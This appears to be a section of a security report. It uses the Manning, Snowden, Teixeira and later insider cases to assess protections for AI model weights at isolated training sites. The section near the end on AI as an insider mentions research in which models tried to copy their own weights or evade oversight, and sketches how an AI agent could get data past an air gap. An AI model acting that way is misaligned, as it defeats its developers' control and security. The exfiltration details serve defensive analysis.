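The intervals before identification are only roughly comparable because their starting points differ. Manning was identified just under four months after the first upload. Snowden's mass downloading began inside the NSA's network. If he took the first files out only after requesting the new workstation in late August 2012, his interval was a little over nine months. The Justice Department dates Teixeira's first posts to January 2022, which would make his interval about 15 months.

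Manning might have gone undetected for much longer if she had not confided in Lamo. WikiLeaks had published the Reykjavik cable in February and the helicopter video in April. In a chat quoted by emptywheel, she told Lamo she thought a diplomatic security team was trying to find out how WikiLeaks had obtained the cable. But so many people could open it that the document alone did not point to her.

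Snowden was due back at work on Monday 3 June 2013, after two weeks of unpaid leave. Booz Allen started looking for him that day and reported him to NSA security two days later, as the first story appeared. He named himself as the source on 9 June. The public record does not show how long the NSA would have needed to identify him if he had stayed in his job.

Investigators identified Teixeira only a week after the first public reports. On 10 April 2023 the FBI interviewed a member of his chat group, who knew him as "Jack", a man who said he served in the Air National Guard. Discord's records gave his full name and home address on 12 April, and agents arrested him there the next day. The classified network's logs then helped confirm the case. Once investigators know which document has leaked, they can use such logs to list everyone who opened it. Before that, they have to look for suspicious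 behaviour among all the network's users.

### Why most alarms are false

Automatic monitoring of a large network produces many false alarms because almost nobody on it is a leaker. The detection rates in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a program monitors 500,000 people, about as many as used SIPRNet in the Defense Department, and five of them are leaking. Each month the program flags 90% of the leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

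true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms: 499,995 × 0.01 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 identifies a real leaker. If each alarm takes four hours to check, checking them all takes 20,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 125 people. An overworked security office would soon start closing cases after a quick look, and those cases might well include the four or five real leakers.

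At a site with 500 people, the same program would produce about five false alarms a month. Checking them would take 20 hours, so one officer could do it properly alongside other work. But if leakers are as rare as on the large network, each alarm is no more likely to be true than it is there. Only one such site in 200 would have a leaker at any time, and across all of them one alarm in 1,100 would be true. The share of true alarms rises only where leakers are more common. At a site with one leaker, the program would produce on average 0.9 true alarms and five false ones a month, so about one alarm in six or seven would be true.

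Even at a small site, five false alarms a month add up to 60 a year. If they were spread randomly among the staff, they would affect about 57 different people, more than a tenth of the total. Most inquiries therefore have to be discreet and easy to close. Otherwise staff will see the monitoring as an overreaction, just as some of Teixeira's colleagues feared that security officials would overreact.

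The 90% detection rate is also an average, so a program could catch nearly every analyst who copied a database and still miss most administrators who did the same. That would be a serious weakness, because administrators can take the most data.

Monitoring is more useful when somebody has a reason to suspect a particular person. Suppose that one in 100 people reported by colleagues for reading material outside their jobs is a leaker. Among 1,000 such people, the program would flag nine of the ten leakers and about ten of the other 990, so nearly half of its alarms would be true. The real share would probably be lower, because innocent but curious employees are more likely than most to trigger the program. Still, these alarms would be far more likely to be true than alarms from the whole network. Teixeira's unit had the memoranda and two intelligence agencies had the logs, but nobody put them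 together until the FBI was investigating him.

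## What was changed after each leak, and what audits found

After each leak, officials first blocked the route by which the material had left the building, which took weeks or months. Limiting what people could read and detecting misuse of their access took years, and auditors repeatedly found that work unfinished.

### After Manning: disc drives and kiosks

The Defense Department already had rules on portable storage when Manning carried out her first disc, but they were meant to keep malicious software out. In October 2008 the department discovered such software on its classified network, and investigators concluded that an infected thumb drive had brought it in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden smuggled out data on thumb drive, officials say* (2013). Strategic Command, then responsible for defending military networks, banned thumb drives and other flash storage that November,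 but disc writers stayed in use. The command relaxed the ban under certain conditions on 12 February 2010 (Garamone, 2010, *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*), three days before Manning carried out the Baghdad helicopter video.

WikiLeaks published the Afghan war reports in late July 2010, and on 12 August the Secretary of Defense ordered two internal studies, one of the department's information security policy and one of how units in the field handled classified material. According to Takai and Ferguson's summary for the Senate, the studies found heavy use of removable media. They also found that nobody had clearly defined who should deal with insider threats, that procedures for reporting security incidents needed improvement, and that the department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. Removable media was the easiest of these problems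 to fix, and the others were still present in Teixeira's unit 12 years later.

By March 2011 the department had disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. It mostly used the Host Based Security System, a program on each workstation that administrators monitor centrally. The program blocks writing and reports every unauthorised attempt. On machines still allowed to write, it reports each write as it happens. Where the department had not yet installed the program, technicians removed the disc-writing software, took out the drive or blocked external devices in the computer's settings.

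The other 12% kept the ability to write because units had to move data to coalition networks and weapons platforms. Takai and Ferguson called this a small number of computers, but if SIPRNet had one machine for each of 500,000 users, 12% would be 60,000 machines. Serbu, who covered the hearing for Federal News Radio, reported that Takai said these machines were at designated kiosks and needed two people to operate them. The written statement gives such kiosks only as an example of the strict controls, so some machines may have been controlled in other ways.

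A kiosk would have made Manning's method harder, because she would have had to ask a second person to help her copy every incident report from two wars. That person might still have agreed, since backup discs were normal in her SCIF, and she could have taken an approved disc out of the building as easily as an unapproved one. A two-person rule for writing discs therefore works best with a register of the discs and a search at the door.

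The State Department withdrew its cables from the database on SIPRNet. Serbu reported that Patrick Kennedy told the Senate the department was still sharing its reporting through other channels. Of the early changes, only this one would have kept the cables from Manning, whatever software or discs she had.

The department also began to replace passwords with smart cards, which hold a digital credential that identifies the user. It planned to issue 500,000 cards by the end of 2012 and to require them on all SIPRNet web servers by mid-2013. Production was slow because the chips had to come from a specially approved manufacturer with limited capacity. The cards would let a site check who was requesting a document and, eventually, what job that person did, but somebody still had to decide what access each job required. Manning used her own account for nearly everything she took, so a card would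 have identified her more reliably but would not have blocked her access.

Monitoring improved more slowly. The NSA had developed a program that picked out questionable events from existing computer logs, and the department planned to test it on SIPRNet in the summer of 2011. More capable commercial tools were expensive even on small networks. By February 2012 Cyber Command could report some kinds of unusual behaviour on SIPRNet, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Corin Stone of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that the FBI and CIA had "robust" programmes for tracking what their users opened, but that those of other agencies, including the NSA, were still maturing.

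### A national policy on insiders

On 7 October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which covers every agency that runs or uses a classified network, along with the agency's contractors. Its text is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Each agency had to put a senior official in charge, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, report on its own compliance every year, and let outsiders check that compliance. A task force led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence had a year to write minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. The order bars the programmes from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing.

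Obama issued the standards in November 2012. They required agencies to monitor employees' activity on classified networks, train staff to report concerns, protect privacy, and gather information for central analysis. The accompanying policy told each agency to combine records from its security, counterintelligence, computer and human resources offices. In principle, this would put a supervisor's complaint next to the same person's search history, which nobody did for Teixeira.

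The policy gave agencies 180 days to establish a programme. The period ended in May 2013, the month Snowden flew to Hong Kong.

### Why a thumb drive still worked at the NSA

The 88% figure applied to SIPRNet, whereas Snowden took his files from NSANet and JWICS. The 2008 restrictions on thumb drives also covered the NSA, but with exceptions, particularly for people who ran networks. A former NSA official told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had special permission to use a thumb drive, and that "people always look at you funny" when you do.

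In June 2013, Defense Department spokesmen said the department had granted many exceptions to its flash drive ban, possibly thousands, to administrators who installed software and ran help desks, according to BusinessTech's *Pentagon flash drive ban has exceptions* (2013). Nobody at headquarters knew the number, because colonels and generals approved exceptions for their own units. The department also said it was in full compliance with its rules. That could be true despite the exceptions, because the rules required units to disable removable media or control it tightly, and an approved exception counted as control.

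There was a practical argument for so many exceptions. Steven Bucci, a former Pentagon official, told BusinessTech that a network of that size needed many administrators, and that giving all the access to a few would expose each of them to more information. If ten administrators split 1,000 servers evenly, a thief among them can copy 100 servers, compared with one if each server has its own administrator. The smaller group is easier to vet and watch, but each member can do more damage, so cutting the number of administrators helps most when combined with limits on what each can reach.

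Some NSA computers still had usable USB ports when the first stories appeared, according to NPR's *Officials* (2013). Snowden's workstation was probably one of them, but the public record does not show whether he had formal permission to use a drive there.

The new monitoring software was late as well. In Reuters' *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), officials said the Hawaii site lacked the latest version because its network connection had too little capacity to run it comfortably. A later Reuters report, quoted in emptywheel's *The Spooks Will Never Have Their Software Self-Spying Working*, said the intelligence agencies as a whole missed a 1 October 2013 deadline for using such software fully. Congress then told the Director of National Intelligence to have the 2012 standards fully in place on the main agencies' Top Secret networks by October 2014.

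The software might not have caught Snowden anyway, since his copying looked like his assigned work. A blocked USB port would have stopped the copying however normal it looked.

### The committee's list of simple changes

The House Intelligence Committee named three "relatively simple changes" that would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden removed or stopped him altogether:

- automatic detection of malicious use of download programs such as Wget;
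- physical removal or disabling of removable media on the workstations of staff with no work reason to use it;
- a requirement that two people take part in any transfer to removable media.

Two-person control is the most convincing measure. Under this rule, Snowden would have needed a colleague to join him on his after-hours visits to his old desk. He had persuaded colleagues to share their credentials, so he might have persuaded one to approve a transfer. But he would have needed approval repeatedly, and each request would have given someone a chance to ask what was on the drive. The second person also needs a way to check the transfer. Nobody can read 100,000 documents before approving a copy, but a colleague can compare the size and source of the files with a written request.

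Whether disabling the ports would have affected Snowden depends on whom the NSA counted as having a work reason to use them. He moved files between servers over the network, which doesn't require a thumb drive. If the NSA had judged each workstation by its tasks, it might well have disabled his port, but if it had exempted administrators as a group, he would have kept it.

Wget detection is the weakest of the three, because other administrators used the program legitimately, but it would have taken little effort to try. An alert whenever someone ran Wget across another agency's pages or colleagues' personal drives would have produced far fewer false alarms than an alert for every large download.

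All three changes deal with files, so Snowden could still have read documents and written down what mattered. Journalists would then have had much less to publish and no original slides to authenticate it. The committee conceded that no agency could eliminate the risk of another such insider.

### "Secure the Net" and the 2016 audit

The NSA began work on its "Secure the Net" programme in June 2013. It grew to 40 initiatives, which tightened controls on computers and data and increased oversight of staff. Lonny Anderson, the agency's chief technology officer, told NPR that September that staff could now use portable storage only in two-person control areas. He said the agency would also tag sensitive documents so that only approved people could open them and supervisors could see what those people did with them. Anderson said no when asked, in effect, whether somebody could repeat what Snowden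 had done.

Progress was slower than that answer implied. According to the House Intelligence Committee, many initiatives were still incomplete in July 2014, including some relatively simple ones. The NSA's director had set a deadline of June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress that it had finished 34 of the 40. Four were still unfinished in August 2016.

Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check the NSA's Secure-the-Net initiatives. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), has since been declassified in part. Auditors chose seven initiatives that they thought carried higher risk, all concerned with privileged users or the movement of data. They found two effective, two partly carried out and three ineffective. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah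 data centre and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University, but not Hawaii. The sites were not a statistical sample, so the findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency.

| Initiative | Result | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | Levels of access based on assigned tasks |
| Count of system administrators | Effective | NSA sorted them into tiers and removed privileges some did not need |
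| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of four sites; no guidance on managing keys |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | Some of the highest-risk administrators not covered |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Monitoring did not extend to all of them |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | No reliable starting figure; numbers rose |
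| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective | No reliable starting figure; numbers rose |

The unlocked racks matter because a two-person rule at the door controls who enters a room but does little to control what they do inside. If two technicians enter together and work on different rows of servers, one can attach a drive to a machine in an open rack while the other is looking elsewhere. A locked rack, with a key that somebody has to sign for, limits each technician to the machine on the work order. The auditors also found that the NSA did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside these rooms.

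Two-stage authentication requires an administrator to prove their identity in at least two ways, for example with a password and a physical card. The NSA claimed that Snowden captured a colleague's password. If the colleague's access had also required a card that the colleague kept, the password alone would not have let Snowden in. NSA officials told the auditors that they had no formal process for deciding which high-risk administrators should get the extra protection first. An August 2016 review by the CIA's inspector general, cited by the committee, found that the CIA had not yet introduced two-stage authentication for either ordinary or privileged users of its main systems.

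#### The missing counts

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure that officials said came from a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. From July to September 2013, the agency removed privileges from one group of users and made them reapply with a justification, but its records show the initiative as completed in July. It did not make the remaining privileged users reapply.

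That exercise should have given the NSA a starting point for reducing the number of privileged users. The auditors found that it instead reported the new count as a reduction, and that the number then rose consistently until May 2016.

The NSA had similar trouble counting its data transfer agents. The old list was also manual and had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the NSA told everyone who wanted to move data on removable media to reapply. By March it had received fewer requests than its estimate of the earlier total, so it recorded a reduction and closed the initiative. The number of approved agents rose over the next 12 months.

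An invented example shows why this proved nothing. If an agency guesses that it has 1,000 transfer agents and 800 people apply, it reports a fall of 200. But if it really had 700 before, the number has risen by 100. Reviewers blacked out the real figures in the public version, so outsiders can't tell how large the increases were.

Schneier on Security's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who suggested that somebody might have deliberately made the lists unusable, either to hide the agency's failings or on behalf of an adversary. The audit offers no evidence for either. Poor record-keeping is enough to explain both losses, and it is a serious fault in itself because the NSA could not say who had the kind of access Snowden had used.

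#### The NSA's reply

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but thought the report unfair. Gregory Smithberger, its chief information officer, wrote that the agency's progress in a short time was "a good news story". The agency had to keep a large network running while its missions changed daily, and it relied on several layers of defence because no single measure could remove the threat. Smithberger's office also said that finishing every initiative by June 2015 had not been feasible.

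The auditors and the NSA disagreed most sharply about planning. The deputy chief information officer had told the auditors that the NSA was more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency asked them to rewrite the sentence reporting this with words such as "tactical" or "sense of urgency". The auditors accepted that the agency had been reacting to an emergency, but kept the sentence. They pointed out that the agency had begun to carry out the initiatives before it assessed the risks to its operations in April 2016, and that it sometimes declared an initiative complete before writing the internal report on it.

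The agency had a better case on data transfer agents. The deputy said its real purpose had been to overhaul approvals so it could identify and vet every agent. A known list of 900 vetted people may well be safer than an unknown number whose permissions nobody has reviewed. But the NSA had told Congress it would reduce the number, and every additional agent is another person who can legitimately carry data out. The auditors also found that approvers did not follow consistent processes, which weakens the claim that vetting had improved.

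The committee pressed for several other changes through intelligence spending laws. It directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most privileged administrators and some of the next tier. It told the Director of National Intelligence to update the shared clearance database as close to immediately as possible. That database had failed to pass on the CIA's doubts about Snowden. Agencies also had to begin continuous evaluation, checking cleared people's records for new problems on an ongoing basis instead of waiting years for the next investigation.

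### After Teixeira: printers, phones and exit checks

On 14 April 2023, the day after Teixeira's arrest, Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, ordered a 45-day security review. Three days later he sent all staff a memorandum with interim instructions, published by the Department of Defense (2023). Every part of the department outside the intelligence agencies had to check whether each person with access to compartmented information still needed it. Staff who learned of a possible leak had to tell both their chain of command and their security manager at once. This requirement contradicted the belief, common in Teixeira's unit, that telling a supervisor was enough.

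Much of the memorandum restated existing rules, such as the requirement for a Top Secret control officer and a system that records when staff receive, copy, transfer or destroy Top Secret information. Anyone checking proper records would have had reason to ask who had authorised Teixeira's printouts and where they were. Austin's measures therefore depended heavily on whether units would follow rules they had previously neglected.

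The memorandum also listed possible next steps for the department, including allowing people to print from JWICS only by exception, cutting distribution lists for intelligence, and carrying out more inspections when people entered or left a SCIF. Exit searches and limits on printing apply directly to Teixeira's method. Without printing rights, he would have had to go back to copying by hand, and an inspector at the door might have found the pages.

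At the end of June Austin approved the review's findings and issued 14 directives, according to DefenseScoop. Offices had to budget for equipment to detect electronic devices in secure rooms, and to plan a joint office to oversee user activity monitoring across the department's networks, Federal News Network reported. The review found no single point of failure, but rules on matters such as electronic devices were ambiguous and units applied them differently, according to Lincoln Daily News. A phone detector would not have stopped Teixeira from taking his photographs, because he took them at home, but it would address the more dangerous possibility of a camera inside the SCIF.

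The review also called for better exchange of information between the agency that vets staff and the commanders who manage their access (Clark, 2023, *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*). Parts of the department assessed themselves by questionnaire, which was a weakness of the review. A unit that misunderstood the need-to-know rule, as Teixeira's did, could have reported in good faith that it followed the rule. Officials also warned against an "overcorrection" that would stop useful intelligence reaching the people who needed it, the same concern that had shaped the response to Manning.

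#### What audit bodies reported in 2023, 2025 and 2026

Many of the department's weaknesses were old. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of DoD OIG-Issued Reports Related to Protecting Classified Information* (2023) counted 690 recommendations over the previous decade. In May 2023, a month after Teixeira's arrest, 185 of them, just over a quarter, were still open.

In December 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reported again on one part of the problem, staff using unapproved messaging services and personal devices for official work. Seven earlier reports had made 48 recommendations, and 22 were still open. Some of the recommendations arose from the pandemic, when parts of the department were unprepared for mass home working and staff used their own phones and laptops.

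A separate inquiry concerned Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, who described a forthcoming military operation in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on 15 March 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that some of what he sent from his personal phone matched information that Central Command had classified as Secret and sent to him. Hegseth confirmed sending the message but declined an interview. As Secretary, he had the authority to declassify such information, so his case differs from Teixeira's. Still, Austin's memorandum had named Signal among the services that staff must not use for non-public information. The incident also shows that a person with a phone can easily carry information across an air gap by typing a few sentences.

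The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined contractors in 2026. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees how companies protect classified information on an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts. In fiscal year 2025, the agency did more than 4,600 reviews and recorded 815 violations, according to ExecutiveGov. Nearly 60% were data spills, in which classified information appeared on an unclassified system, and 11.5% involved improper storage. Another 1,032 vulnerabilities remained open. The totals do not separate accidents from deliberate acts, and many of the spills may have been accidental.

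In another report, the GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Air Force carry out insider-threat assessments that rules already required, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon must do better to safeguard public information, GAO warns*. The Defense Department agreed with 11 of the report's 12 recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

These figures show that the department still had not done some required work more than two years after Teixeira's arrest. They don't measure how many units now restrict printing from JWICS or search people at the exit.

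### Later cases as a test of the reforms

By Stone's account, the CIA had a "robust" programme in 2012, but it evidently did not cover every network. In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated development network. Prosecutors said he kept a way back in after managers revoked his administrator privileges, copied backup files and deleted logs. WikiLeaks began publishing the material as "Vault 7" in March 2017.

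The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) put the loss at 180 gigabytes or more. It found that developers shared administrator passwords, that the network had no effective controls on removable media, and that nobody monitored what users did. The agency learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, almost a year after it happened. The task force acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. Each of these weaknesses had already come up in the official response to Manning or Snowden. In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and unrelated offences.

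The case of Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, ended faster. On 17 October 2024 he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran and took them home. Images of them were on social media the next day, and the FBI arrested him in Cambodia on 12 November, less than four weeks later. Few people are likely to have both opened and printed those two documents, so access and printing records would have given investigators a short list of suspects. Rahman pleaded guilty and was sentenced in June 2025 to 37 months in prison.

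Rahman's quick arrest is limited evidence that the reforms worked. Investigators found Teixeira even faster, in about a week, counting from the first public reports. According to the Justice Department, Rahman had also been carrying printed documents out since the spring of 2024, so neither the printer controls nor any exit checks at his workplace had stopped him.

Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked in the division that looks for insider threats. Prosecutors say he offered classified information to a friendly foreign government, and that the FBI heard of the offer in March 2025. An undercover agent posed as an official of that government and arranged to receive material. According to the Justice Department, Laatsch then copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the notes out over about three days. The FBI arrested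 him on 29 May 2025. None of the information is known to have reached a foreign state.

According to the government, Laatsch's offer exposed him. Manning was also caught because she told somebody. If an insider contacts nobody until the material is outside, investigators can't catch them this way before it leaves, so the search at the door remains the last check.

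## How far the three cases apply to an isolated AI training site

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took documents. An AI training site has many documents worth taking, from source code to notes on which experiments worked, but it also holds model weights, which people don't read and which are of little use unless the thief gets nearly all of them. The three leaks are therefore a better guide to how an insider might steal a training method than to how one might steal a model.

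### The size of the weights

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers commonly store each one in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up

1,000 billion × 2 bytes = 2,000 billion bytes,

or 2 terabytes. The plain text of Manning's 250,000 diplomatic cables came to about 1.5 billion bytes, less than a thousandth of that. On discs like hers, the weights would fill about 2,900, and a person who carried out one disc a day would need nearly eight years. Compression would save much less than it did for her, because weights look almost random and contain few repeated patterns for a program to shorten.

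But compact discs are a 1980s technology, and portable drives that hold 2 terabytes or more now fit in a pocket. The table uses an assumed write speed of a billion bytes a second for a fast one.

| Route | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Reduced copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact discs of 700 million bytes | About 2,900 discs | About 710 discs |
| Network link of 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
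| Network link held to 1 million bytes per second | 23 days | 6 days |
| One portable drive | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |

Before taking anything out of the site, an insider who can run programs on the weights could make a reduced copy that stores each parameter in four bits instead of 16. Sella Nevo, who directs a centre at the research organisation RAND and led its study of how to protect weights, said in an interview that such copies work reasonably well (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

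Nevo also suggested that an attacker might need only an eighth of a "mixture of experts", a model made of several sub-networks that share the work. That would reduce the total to about 60 billion bytes, but an eighth of most such models probably wouldn't work on its own, because they select among their sub-networks at many layers for nearly every word.

The large size of the weights helps the defender on a network. RAND (2024) argued that it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, so a large transfer either stands out or takes a very long time. Edher (2026), in *So you think you can airgap?*, a talk on Anthropic's approach, also relied on the contrast between terabytes of weights and ordinary traffic of a few megabytes a second.

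A site with no outside connection has no outbound traffic to limit. A thief there has to use a drive, which fills in about half an hour, so the size of the data offers little protection. Whether the theft succeeds depends on which machines accept a drive and whether anyone finds the drive at the door.

### What part of a model is worth

A diplomatic cable makes sense by itself. If the Army had caught Manning the day after she sent WikiLeaks the Reykjavik cable, WikiLeaks would still have had that cable and the war reports she had sent earlier.

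A model produces an answer by passing data through its layers in order, so someone with only the first half of the layers can't get an answer. The pieces also have to come from the same saved checkpoint, because training keeps changing the model's weights. An insider who removed 20 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to take a 2-terabyte checkpoint, and an arrest on day 60 would leave a buyer with very little they could use.

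Manning carried material out on at least seven days, and nearly every trip gave WikiLeaks something it could publish. Someone stealing model weights on small drives would run a similar risk on each trip but gain almost nothing until the last one. With one large drive, however, the thief would need only one trip, so the site would have only one chance to stop the theft.

A complete copy of a model's weights is worth far more than any single cable. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights can run the model with only suitable computers and knowledge of its architecture (the plan of its layers and connections), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running a leading model at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Nevo added that the thief could remove safeguards trained into the model and would escape any monitoring by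 its developer.

In the summary of a conference talk, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that he expected AI to give software defenders a permanent advantage by finding security bugs before release. He added that this advantage depended on one item, the weights of the model finding the bugs, and would "invert overnight" if they leaked. No single document in the three leaks was comparably important.

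### Secrets that fit on a page

RAND concentrated on weights partly because it thought them easier to protect than an architecture. An architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently.

The same is true of many training methods. A method might consist of a formula, a few settings and the order in which to use different kinds of data. A one-page method takes up about 3,000 bytes as text, and 2 terabytes would hold more than 600 million such pages. A researcher could copy the essentials onto a sticky note, as a colleague saw Teixeira do with intelligence, or remember them. Blocked ports and limits on outgoing traffic would not prevent either.

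A stolen method is worth less than a stolen model in one respect, because the recipient still has to use it to train a model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. But a method may spare a competitor months of failed experiments, and it may be the main thing missing for a well-funded rival that already has the computers and data.

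### Linwei Ding at Google

The AI case closest to the three leaks involved documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

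While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, within two weeks of resigning. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, about 22 months after the first uploads. A later indictment alleged that he had taken more than 1,000 separate files, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

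In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

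On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also owes nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

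An isolated site would have blocked Ding's method, because he sent the files over the internet. But he might still have carried the documents out. He could have taken home 2,000 pages on paper, as Teixeira did, at eight or nine pages a day over roughly 240 working days. As plain text, the pages would take up about six million bytes and fill less than a hundredth of one of Manning's discs, though chip drawings would need more space.

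Ding's sentence also differs greatly from Teixeira's 15 years. Teixeira pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act, whereas Ding's remaining convictions are for stealing a company's trade secrets, which carries a maximum of ten years per count. A private developer's secrets are not normally classified, so staff who steal them may face much lighter penalties than a soldier who leaks classified material.

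### A smaller staff with familiar jobs

Compared with SIPRNet's half a million users, an isolated training site might have a few hundred or a few thousand staff in one place, and only some of them would need access to the weights.

Nevo warned that even a small group could be too large. If a company gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a theft is almost two-thirds. The table shows the results for other group sizes and levels of reliability.

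| Chance that each person is reliable | Theft with 5 people | Theft with 50 people | Theft with 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.999% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The result depends heavily on the 98%, an unmeasured figure that Nevo chose to illustrate how little a manager can know about 50 people. If one in 50 SIPRNet users had been willing to leak, the network would have had about 10,000 leakers, far more than the public record shows. But no foreign service was offering most SIPRNet users a fortune for one file. People with access to valuable weights would attract much more attention from recruiters, so they may be more likely to leak than SIPRNet users were. In every row, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to five removes most of the risk.

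The jobs at a training site also resemble those of the three leakers. A researcher's job is most like Manning's, which required her to consult a wide range of material. But Manning couldn't use a report without reading it, whereas a researcher usually only has to run the model. RAND pointed out that most uses of weights don't require free access to all of them, so a site can let researchers send the model questions and receive answers without letting them copy the weights. Researchers will still learn the training methods, however.

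A cluster administrator, who maintains the training computers, is closest to Snowden. Training runs save checkpoints often, and a checkpoint that allows training to resume can be several times larger than the weights. If a site saves 10 terabytes every hour, its storage takes in 240 terabytes a day, and a stolen copy of 2 terabytes adds less than 1%. Monitoring the volume of internal copying would therefore work no better than it did in Hawaii. Copying 2 terabytes to a portable drive would be very conspicuous, provided that somebody recorded what went onto it.

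A maintenance technician most resembles Teixeira, as neither job requires opening the files on the machines. The technician may have a better opportunity to take data out than Teixeira did, because the work includes removing failed storage drives. The technician may also work for a company other than the developer. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about rented data centres, argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the company that hosts them. A developer that owns its site avoids part of this problem, but suppliers' engineers may still have to come in to repair specialised equipment.

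An AI model could itself be an insider, a possibility with no counterpart in the three cases. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urged the US government to treat AI models with authorised access as potential insiders. They called the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one posed by people, and listed Manning and Snowden among the human precedents. They cited research in which models had tried to copy their own weights or evade oversight, but cautioned that a model may behave differently in real use.

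An AI agent at a site with a real air gap is only partly comparable to Manning, Snowden and Teixeira. It could find and gather files faster than Manning did with Wget, but it can't carry a disc out of the building. It would need to persuade a person to take the data out, or hide the data in a transfer that staff had approved.

### Thieves without an audience

Each of the three leakers wanted other people to see the material, which helped to expose them. A spy or a commercial thief has strong reason to keep the theft secret. Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed secrets to Cuban intelligence from 1985 to 2001, including the identities of undercover officers. According to Nevo, the Cubans approached her after she had spoken openly against US policy in Central America. She was not exposed by a newspaper story or a chat group in that time.

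Peter Williams is a more recent example and a closer match for the theft of weights. He ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools for Western governments. TechCrunch's *How an ex-L3Harris Trenchant boss stole and sold cyber exploits to Russia* reported that he had privileged access to the company's air-gapped network, could view its logs, and used a portable hard drive to smuggle out eight exploits, which are tools that take advantage of software flaws.

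Williams sold the stolen exploits to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) dates the thefts from 2022 to 2025 and says the broker advertises the Russian government as a customer. Williams knew classified work from several years at Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

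The Trenchant executive signed contracts worth $4 million, and his lawyer blamed severe job stress and exhaustion, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. TechCrunch's *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* reported that he received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. Like Snowden, he had unusual technical access, but he never sought publicity, and he kept stealing for about three years.

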